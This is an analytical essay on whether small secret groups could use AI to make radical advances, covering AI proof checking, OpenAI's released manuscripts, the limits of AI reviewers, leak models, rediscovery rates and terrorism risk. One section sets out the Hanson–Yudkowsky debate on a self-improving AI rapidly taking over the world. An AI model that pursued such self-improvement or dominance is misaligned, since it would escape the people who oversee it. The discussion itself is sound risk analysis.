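With Lean, mathematicians can check a result without showing it to anyone. Its kernel, a small program, confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. A group can run these programs on its own computers. Formalising a proof needn't take long. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

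Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what it should. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted the statement of that hypothesis. But a group with a secret new result has to write the statement itself, and careful people often get this wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people had translated into Lean and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. A closed group could run the same kind of audit, so AI can reduce this problem too.

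A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but the proof factorised the expression wrongly. When they asked for a Lean version, the model used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result despite the error in the written proof.

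They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one estimate, the paper claims that four extra derivatives of a function are enough, while the Lean version needs five. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution. A group that only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore such differences, but one that builds something using a formula from the written paper may be relying on a part that Lean never checked.

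### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof and that OpenAI admits some of the others may contain errors. The release gives outsiders a rare chance to see how well a closed organisation checks work done mostly by AI.

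OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a wrong sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits the company's internal audit with noticing the mistake, but Infobae credits outside experts.

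Outsiders have since checked only a small part of the release in any depth. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OSVerify, a checking tool that Liu's collaborators built, found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the 372 groups of results for reusable ideas, but does not certify the proofs.

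Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable. He worries about the majority that have no Lean proof, and wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Poor writing also slows checking. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

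The eleven preprints are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate for the whole release. They do suggest that a closed organisation can use AI to reach mostly correct conclusions while missing mistakes in the details. Such mistakes do the most harm when later work depends on them, as it did in the three withdrawn manuscripts.

OpenAI had misjudged its results before. In October 2025, its staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom pointed out that the model had only found published solutions he didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A secret group that made this mistake would have nobody like Bloom to correct it and would overestimate its lead. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a set of questions from mathematicians'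 own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Liu, experts judged about five of the ten answers correct.

### How well AI reviewers find errors

Most research can't be checked with a Lean proof, so a closed group has to rely on AI models that read a draft as a referee would. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its objections matched a known error.

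More recent results in mathematics are better. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts examined 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26 of them. The judge could compare each proof with a human one, which a group with a new result could not do. It raised the three false alarms because it treated a case that appeared only in the human proof as essential. The 26 out of 29 figure also excludes any errors the judge missed.

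Liu describes a test that counts missed errors. The methods had to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting no more than 5% of correct ones. They all used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. In OSVerify, one agent splits a proof into parts and suggests possible errors, and another decides whether each suggested error is real.

| Method | Wrong competition proofs rejected (Putnam) | Wrong proofs rejected (Hard2Verify) | Wrong research proofs rejected (First Proof) |
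|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 readings | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained judge | 90% | 83% | 62% |

A zero means the method could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting every proof. On the research problems, even the best method accepted 38% of the wrong proofs.

The researchers chose a weak model to imitate problems that a model can't solve reliably. A frontier model would probably do better on these proofs, but a group attempting a radical advance will often be working at the limit of its model's ability, however good the model is.

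### Copies of one model are not separate reviewers

The voting results also show why a group can't solve the problem by running more copies of a model. On Hard2Verify, one reading caught 54% of the wrong proofs. If 16 readings were independent, rejecting every proof that at least four of them flagged would catch over 99% of wrong proofs and reject fewer than 1% of correct ones. The actual vote caught 69%. Copies of a model share the same parameters and training data, so they tend to miss the same errors.

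The earlier calculation for human reviewers already allowed for flaws that a whole group overlooks. If q is the chance that one copy catches a given flaw, and b is the share of flaws that no copy can notice, the chance that a flaw survives k copies is

b + (1 − b) × (1 − q/(1 − b))ᵏ

In the table, q is still 0.3, and b is 0.5, which is a guess. The project again has five steps, each 90% likely to be right before review.

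| Reviewers per step | Flaw survives independent reviewers | Flaw survives copies of one model | All five steps right, independent reviewers | All five steps right, copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| 10 | 3% | 50% | 99% | 77% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 50% | Almost 100% | 77% |

Without any review, all five steps would be right 59% of the time, so the copies do help. But after the first three or so, more copies add almost nothing. Adding people who miss different things would help much more. If three colleagues with independent errors also check each step, a flaw has a 17% chance of going undetected, and all five steps are right 92% of the time. The same colleagues without AI would get all five right 84% of the time.

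A group could try models from different companies, but those models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

A different method of checking may help more than a different model. Liu and two coauthors had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. They ran twelve rounds of checks on an early draft with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and found nothing wrong. The tool OSVerify then found an error using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. This is one success for a tool from Liu's own circle, and errors the tool misses are harder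 to notice.

### Claims that need an experiment

No program can check an experimental claim the way Lean checks a proof. Lean can confirm that a prediction follows from a theory, but not that a sample was pure or an instrument was set correctly. An AI reviewer has only the researchers' records, so it may point out a missing control, but it can't detect that someone mislabeled a tube.

A secret group also has to spend scarce laboratory time repeating its own experiments, probably with the same instrument, supplies and habits as the first time. AI therefore reduces the disadvantages of secrecy much less in biology or engineering than in mathematics.

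### Missing colleagues and missing ideas

Colleagues also contribute ideas and skills, and groups of AI agents can imitate some of this. Jimenez et al. outline a team in which separate agents propose explanations, criticise them, test them against data and coordinate the work.

Mathematicians already use something similar. Liu describes Pharos, a free, open-source system that divides a problem among several agents and records each intermediate result once a checker has accepted it. Running on GPT-6 Astra, Pharos took just under 20 hours, without human help, to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a result in geometry that had already been proved. The final proof needed only four of the 273 intermediate results Pharos established. Three people had failed to solve the same problem with GPT-6 Astra Pro in the ordinary chat interface, despite giving it many rounds of mathematical guidance.

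A group could use such a system in place of colleagues it can't safely recruit. Hints from experts still helped, and a second run that started with them took under 12 hours. The problem was also precisely stated, and agents did much worse on the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave them.

Extra ideas could help a secret group more than better checking. In Bostrom's simple model, a group of ten researchers has a 10% chance of finding all five missing ideas without outside help. If AI agents made the group as productive as twenty researchers, the chance would rise to 48%. Perfect checking would leave it at 10%, because a reviewer who only catches mistakes adds no ideas.

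Agents may not add new ideas efficiently, because copies of one model may all search in the same places. Fazelpour and colleagues discuss an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers who rely on AI believe they are exploring all the possibilities but converge on a few. A secret group is especially vulnerable to this because it has no outsiders to suggest alternatives. However, if researchers everywhere consult the same models, their ideas may become more alike, and a secret group will then lose less by not hearing outsiders' ideas.

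### Fewer people who could talk

If agents do some of the work, fewer people need to know the secret. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how the chance of exposure grows with the number of people who know and with time. When that number stays constant, his formula is

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

L is the chance that someone exposes the secret within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year. Grimes's estimate of p, which he meant to favour the conspirators, is about four in a million. It gives these results:

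| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.008% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 12,500 | 3 | 14% |
| 125,000 | 3 | 70% |

The last row has as many people as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Most of the project's workers didn't know what they were making, so the row for 1,000 people may be a better comparison for the project.

By these figures, a team of ten would gain almost no secrecy by replacing members with agents, because its risk of a leak is already close to zero. A programme that cut its staff from 125,000 to 12,500 would reduce its risk of a leak from 70% to 14%. But most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran factories, which today's agents can't do.

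The leak rate has a weak basis. Grimes derived it from three exposed secrets: the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. The sample omits secrets that nobody has exposed, so it overstates how often secrets leak. His rough head counts may also include many people who knew little, which would understate the leak rate among those who really knew.

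Large government agencies are a poor guide to how well ten people in a rented laboratory would keep a secret, since the ten may quarrel, boast or lose their nerve. If each of them had a 1% chance of talking in a given year, the risk of a leak over two years would be 17%. With three people and some AI agents, it would be 6%. The formula covers only leaks from inside, and a supplier or neighbour may notice the project even if all its members stay silent.

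### What AI research leaves behind

Using AI can also create evidence of a project. A company that runs a model for customers can record what they ask and what their agents do, so a group using such a service has to trust at least one outsider with its ideas. This worries ordinary researchers too. Information Age reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas on the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI denies this.

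Large computing jobs are visible to whoever supplies the servers or electricity, even if the supplier doesn't know what the jobs are for. Physical research requires people to buy equipment and materials and to work somewhere, and better software does little to change that.

Agents also leave an unusually complete record inside the project. Pharos, for example, lists the strategies it has tried and the results it has accepted, and stores human instructions word for word. In older projects, much of the knowledge existed only in people's heads, where no single spy could collect it. A defector or thief who copied the files of a project run by agents might get almost everything, including records of what failed. Fewer people may be able to betray such a project, but each of them may be able to give away more.

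A group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware doesn't have to reveal its requests to an AI company. Anyone looking for dangerous work must then rely more on equipment, materials, premises and people who talk. Building a physical weapon should still leave many such signs, though a project in pure mathematics may leave few. But open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so they will usually be worse at finding their own mistakes.

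### Who gains most

Small groups probably gain the most compared with what they had before, because they had too few reviewers and specialists. But large closed organisations can use the same tools on a far larger scale. At the prices outsiders pay, 1% of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for about thirty times as many agents as a team of ten with $3 million could afford. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had used about $15 million of computing on Navier–Stokes, five times that team's budget. OpenAI denies their allegations.

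An AI company also doesn't need an outside provider to run its models. Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. He found the proof late on 15 November, then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, as Mint reports. The proof remained a company secret until he announced it on 20 November.

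OpenAI has kept some results private for longer. In September 2026 it said its model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it didn't say which ones until October. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

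OpenAI can therefore have outsiders examine a result without making it public. A small group could hardly ask five leading physicists to examine a result without revealing its project. But even OpenAI, which has its own experts and unreleased models, needs outside help. At a meeting in London in October, mathematicians complained that the AI companies' secrecy makes needless errors more likely.

AI might also make compartmentalisation less harmful. In the earlier example of 100 people in ten sealed teams, only 9% of pairs could talk to each other. An AI system with access to every team's files could identify when one team had already solved another's problem, and pass on only the part the second team needed. A single team of ten people who already share everything would gain nothing from such a system. No study appears to have tested this approach in a secret programme. But anyone who broke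 into the system could steal the work of all ten teams.

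## What a secret advance would be worth to its makers

A secret discovery can be useful to its makers in two ways. It can let them do something their rivals can't until the rivals catch up. A state that wants to read its neighbours' messages for twenty years needs a lead of this kind. A discovery can also let a group do a certain amount of damage, which is what a cult that wants to kill as many people as possible needs. The cult has to reach that threshold only once, however many others could do the same, and it needs to keep its secret only until it acts.

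A discovery can also be worth very little to the people who hold it, as public-key cryptography was to GCHQ.

### Hanson's case against closed projects

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks a closed project has almost no chance of a broad lead, because progress is the sum of many small contributions. He made this argument in a dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky that began in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. They mainly disagreed about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world, but Hanson's argument applies to any closed team.

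Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that keeps using its tools to build better ones, and keeps the main improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool also needs thousands of small insights from the many people who build and use it.

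Engelbart showed his work to a thousand computer professionals, so his case is about a head start rather than secrecy. Still, if a team with brilliant ideas and outside contact couldn't get far ahead, an isolated team should find it harder to do so.

Hanson accepts that small secret teams can sometimes win. In a later post, *How Different AGI Software*, he says a firm can do well by giving one product to a small team that shares little, since one innovation can make a big difference to one product. But a country that stopped sharing with others would hurt itself badly, because it depends on innovations in thousands of products at once. On this view, a group's chance of gaining a lead depends on how many things it is trying to be good at.

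### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks a fairly small change has led to an enormous jump at least once in history. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar structure, yet humans dominate the planet. An AI might make a similar jump after a few improvements to its design.

He also thinks AI differs from UberTool because it could improve its own ability to make improvements. He compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which produces exponential growth, rather than spending it and getting the same amount each year. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a look back at the debate, he expected the jump to take weeks or hours, not years. He also expected the gains to stay in one place, because AIs with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned.

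Hanson replied that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees by accumulating culture, which is a way of sharing. Chimpanzees couldn't copy it, whereas latecomers to farming and industry could copy the first adopters and still gain a lot. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

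Some of what has happened since favours Hanson. Anyone can now copy an open-weight model, and these models trail the best closed ones by months, so gains in AI have spread more easily than Yudkowsky expected. But AI companies use their best models themselves before selling them, which keeps some of the gains within those companies for a while.

Even if Yudkowsky is right, a low-resource group probably would not win. If it rents its AI, it gets each improvement at the same time as every other customer. The big lead would go to whoever owned the self-improving system.

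### Ten researchers against ten thousand

Suppose ten researchers work in secret while 10,000 others work in the open, and each researcher produces one unit of progress a year. AI then multiplies output a hundredfold, either for the secret group alone or for everyone.

| Who has the AI | Secret group's output | Open researchers' output | Group's output as a share of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
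| The group alone | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

An isolated group falls far behind in all three cases. Even if it alone could use the AI, it would need a thousandfold boost to keep pace.

A group that practises only output secrecy does better, because it has everything the others publish plus its own results. After a year as the only user of the AI, it would be 10% ahead. But the open researchers could produce another 1,000 units in about five weeks, or in less than nine hours if everyone had the AI.

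The example assumes that a thousand times as many researchers produce a thousand times as much. Output might instead rise only with the square root of their number, because they duplicate one another's work. In that case, if only the group has the AI and it still multiplies the group's output a hundredfold, the group would produce about three times as much as all the others together. But if the AI works like a hundredfold increase in staff, with agents that also duplicate one another's work, the group would produce only 32% as much as the others. If everyone has the AI, the group would produce about 3% as much as the others in both cases.

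The group can also get ahead if few others are working on its problem. Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 open researchers work on it. If only the group has the AI, it produces 50 times as much as those 20 do. If everyone has the AI, the group produces half as much as they do, so it still has a fair chance of solving the problem first. This fits Hanson's view that a small secret team can win on one product.

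Yudkowsky objects that the multiplier need not stay fixed. Suppose the group has an AI that improves itself, so that the group's output doubles every month while everyone else's stays the same. If the group starts with a thousandth of the others' output, it overtakes them in ten months. But suppose the others get each improvement four months after the group does. The group then stays 16 times as productive per person, but it has so few people that it never produces more than 1.6% of what the others do. With these numbers, it could match their output only if its improvements took about ten months to leak. The dispute therefore depends largely on how fast improvements spread compared with how fast they compound.

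A state may also want a lead over one rival's equipment rather than over the world's science, and equipment changes slowly. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that these submarines will serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years. Generous and colleagues think AI agents might help solve problems such as identifying vehicles under the sea. If a poor state solved this problem in secret, rivals might publish the same method within two years, but the submarines would be vulnerable for much longer. The state would still need sensors and weapons to use the method.

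### How soon others find the same thing

The known cases of independent rediscovery give very different rates. Outsiders published Cocks's method less than three and a half years after he wrote it down, but took about fifteen years to match IBM's secret technique for attacking codes. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every year and the average wait is w years, the chance that a secret lasts t years is

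e^(−t/w)

The last two rows of the table suppose that AI makes the outsiders ten times as fast, which is a guess.

| Average wait for rediscovery | Secret lasts one year | Secret lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 94% | 72% |
| 3.5 years | 75% | 24% |
| 1.5 years (15 years with AI) | 51% | 4% |
| 0.35 years (3.5 years with AI) | 6% | Almost 0% |

Two cases are too few to establish a general rate, and these two are a biased sample. Historians can measure how long a rediscovery took only if the first discoverers eventually come forward, and secrets that nobody has found again don't appear in the record. The true average wait could be much longer than fifteen years.

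The wait must also depend on how many people are looking. Rivals were close behind or already ahead on several of the AI results of 2026, including the Navier–Stokes solution, the Riemann proof and the enzyme system. The two mathematical questions were among the most famous in the world. A group working on a question nobody else has thought of may keep its answer to itself for decades, although a valuable question is likely to occur to others as well.

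Using an advance can also shorten the time before rivals match it. The three physicists of the Nth Country Experiment said that knowing a bomb was possible helped them, and everyone knew that after August 1945. A state that wins a battle with a new weapon shows its rivals what to look for. Codebreakers can use their advance less visibly, which is one reason their secrets last.

Rediscovery matters much less to a group that wants to do damage, because the group doesn't need a lead. It loses only if somebody else finds the same thing, recognises the danger and builds a defence before the group acts.

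### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study how wars that don't pit great powers against each other could add to catastrophic risks from AI. For terrorism they use a standard formula:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state groups attempt a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the chance that an attempt works, and severity is how much harm a successful attack does. If groups made two attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, the expected harm would be 200 deaths a year. Doubling any one factor would double that figure, and doubling all three would multiply it by eight.

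The formula doesn't include how the attackers compare with anyone else. A group with a thousandth of the world's research output could still do enormous harm.

Kempkey and colleagues consider three ways AI and conflict could change these factors as AI improves. They take their terms from a scale that British intelligence analysts use.

| Kind of help | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
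|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and technology that spread from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

War zones mainly affect the success rate because people learn skills there that they can't get from a download, such as using a weapon under real conditions. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones, but the growth in attacks began before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues also point out that what has spread this way so far is human skill, not AI.

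AI help with planning could affect both how many people attempt attacks and how often they succeed. A chatbot can answer questions, which a manual can't, and using one doesn't involve another person who might inform on the plotter. People who would never have found a human adviser might therefore try an attack. But bomb-making manuals have been easy to find for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because carrying out an attack is difficult in other ways. Several people used AI to plan attacks in 2025, and there is little evidence that it helped them succeed.

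Coordination is the most speculative of the three. Iran spent forty years building its network of allied armed groups, and AI might let another state build one faster by handling routine communication and logistics. Nobody has yet seen AI enable a kind of cooperation between groups that was impossible before.

These ratings express how confident Kempkey and colleagues are that a factor will rise, not how much, so a highly likely increase could be tiny. The ratings also assume that armed groups get AI systems capable enough to matter. Kempkey and colleagues warn that, given recent research, they may have underestimated the severity of biological attacks.

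A radical advance would mostly make a successful attack more severe, because nobody would have prepared a defence against a new weapon. It could also make an attack less likely to succeed, because nobody would have found the weapon's faults. If a new weapon would kill 100 times as many people as a familiar one when it worked, but was 1,000 times less likely to work, choosing it would cut the expected deaths by nine tenths.

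### Why most terrorists don't experiment

Most terrorist groups seem to make a similar judgement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that these groups usually prefer cheap and reliable methods. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A bomb that fails to explode wastes money and embarrasses the group. Few members are elite scientists, and long experiments give the police more time to find the group.

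When terrorists innovate, they tend to adapt existing methods. The September 11 attackers, for example, combined hijacking with suicide attacks, both old methods. CSIS therefore expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent and to matter most in propaganda and recruitment. A contagious disease is also a poor weapon for many groups because it could kill their own supporters.

Byman and Subrahmanian accept that there are exceptions. Cults such as Aum Shinrikyo may want the world to end, and the FBI now has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society and hope to make it collapse. These people resemble Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. They have no supporters to protect and may not mind if a weapon also kills them.

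A few such groups could be enough. Suppose ten of them exist and each has a 1% chance a year of carrying out a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one success in ten years is 63%, even if thousands of other groups prefer guns. If each has only a 0.01% chance a year, the ten-year figure falls to 1%. Knowing that most terrorists are cautious doesn't help much in choosing between these estimates, because they differ only in the success rate of the exceptional groups.

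The 80% figure also counts attacks, not deaths. If 10,000 ordinary attacks kill three people each, they kill 30,000 in total. A single attempt with a 10% chance of killing a million people has an expected death toll of 100,000.

The record of the exceptions is mildly reassuring. Aum's biological programme failed, partly because members were afraid to bring their leader bad news. AI could supply some of the expertise the group lacked, but it wouldn't make such a leader listen. However, one or two people with an AI system would have no hierarchy to distort their work.

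Experts' numerical estimates of the danger usually cover a broader set of risks. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about AI risks between 2025 and 2030. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, the experts gave a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome from cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. An event counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack might do without killing anyone. The estimate also covers attacks by powerful states and by people who use known weapons, so the chance that a small group invents something new and kills a million people with it must be lower.

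### Restricting the best models

One proposed response is to keep the most capable models away from people who might misuse them. Companies can refuse dangerous requests, check who their customers are, guard their models against theft and decline to release the weights. These measures should reduce both the attempt rate and the success rate in the formula.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues object in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that such controls become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that they block good uses along with bad ones. Generous and colleagues add that model safeguards are easy to break and that the United States can't control what other countries release. In May 2026, the website Hugging Face hosted 368,944 models that generate text, by CSIS's count. Most are far too weak to help with original research, but policing them all would probably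 be hard.

Supporters of restriction often compare it with nuclear non-proliferation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues in response that non-proliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could enforce it to some extent because the need for enriched uranium creates a physical bottleneck. A trained model is a file, and nobody can recall the copies once it is public.

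Restricting access to AI models may still work better against groups seeking radical advances than against people repeating known work. Last year's open-weight model may be enough to repeat known work, but a radical advance probably requires one of the best models, which companies can guard most closely. Even imperfect restrictions could therefore delay a group seeking such an advance.

### Using the delay

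Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wants governments to plan around that delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers", which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread of AI. *Helen Toner*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, explains that a buffer is the time between a capability's first demonstration and its becoming widely accessible, which society can use to build defences. Bernardi and colleagues make a similar case for adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm expected once a capability has spread to a given extent.

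Better defences mostly reduce the success rate and severity of attacks, wherever the attackers got their AI. They may also help against natural disease and ordinary crime, so some of the money would be well spent even if no attack came.

The main difficulty is time. Open-weight models may match a new capability within months, though one that takes millions of dollars of computing to use could stay out of a small group's reach for years. A software company can fix a flaw in weeks, but a country needs much longer to build vaccine factories or improve ventilation in public buildings. Generous and colleagues discuss a distributed system of rapid countermeasures against chemical and biological weapons, but note that governments have always been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never arrive.

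Secrecy also deprives defenders of a buffer, which begins only when a discovery is demonstrated. If a small group makes the discovery first and tells nobody, defenders get no warning. This should be uncommon as long as the richest developers reach each new level of AI capability first, look for the danger and report it. Generous and colleagues want the United States to run such a search on a very large scale, because nobody has a theory that predicts what 100,000 AI agents might find. The searchers would then have to protect the dangerous discoveries they collected.

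### Withholding dangerous findings

Scientists who find something dangerous can decide not to publish it, so a small group that needs it has to find it independently. In Bostrom's simple model, a team of ten that needs one idea beyond the published literature has a 63% chance of success. If researchers withhold one idea they would have published, the team needs two, and its chance falls to 40%.

AI could more than cancel this effect. If agents made the ten people as productive as twenty, their chance of finding both ideas would be 75%, higher than before anyone withheld anything. Rediscovery weakens the policy further, because a laboratory that keeps a result secret can't stop another from finding and publishing it, and AI may make that happen sooner.

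Withholding a discovery also makes defence harder. The people who design vaccines or repair software need to know what they are defending against, and most of them work outside the laboratory that made the discovery. Researchers can share a finding with a few trusted defenders, just as people who find software flaws often tell the manufacturer before the public. This works when one company can fix the flaw and send the repair to everyone, but less well for a biological finding, where the defenders might include thousands of doctors and officials in many countries, any of whom could leak it.
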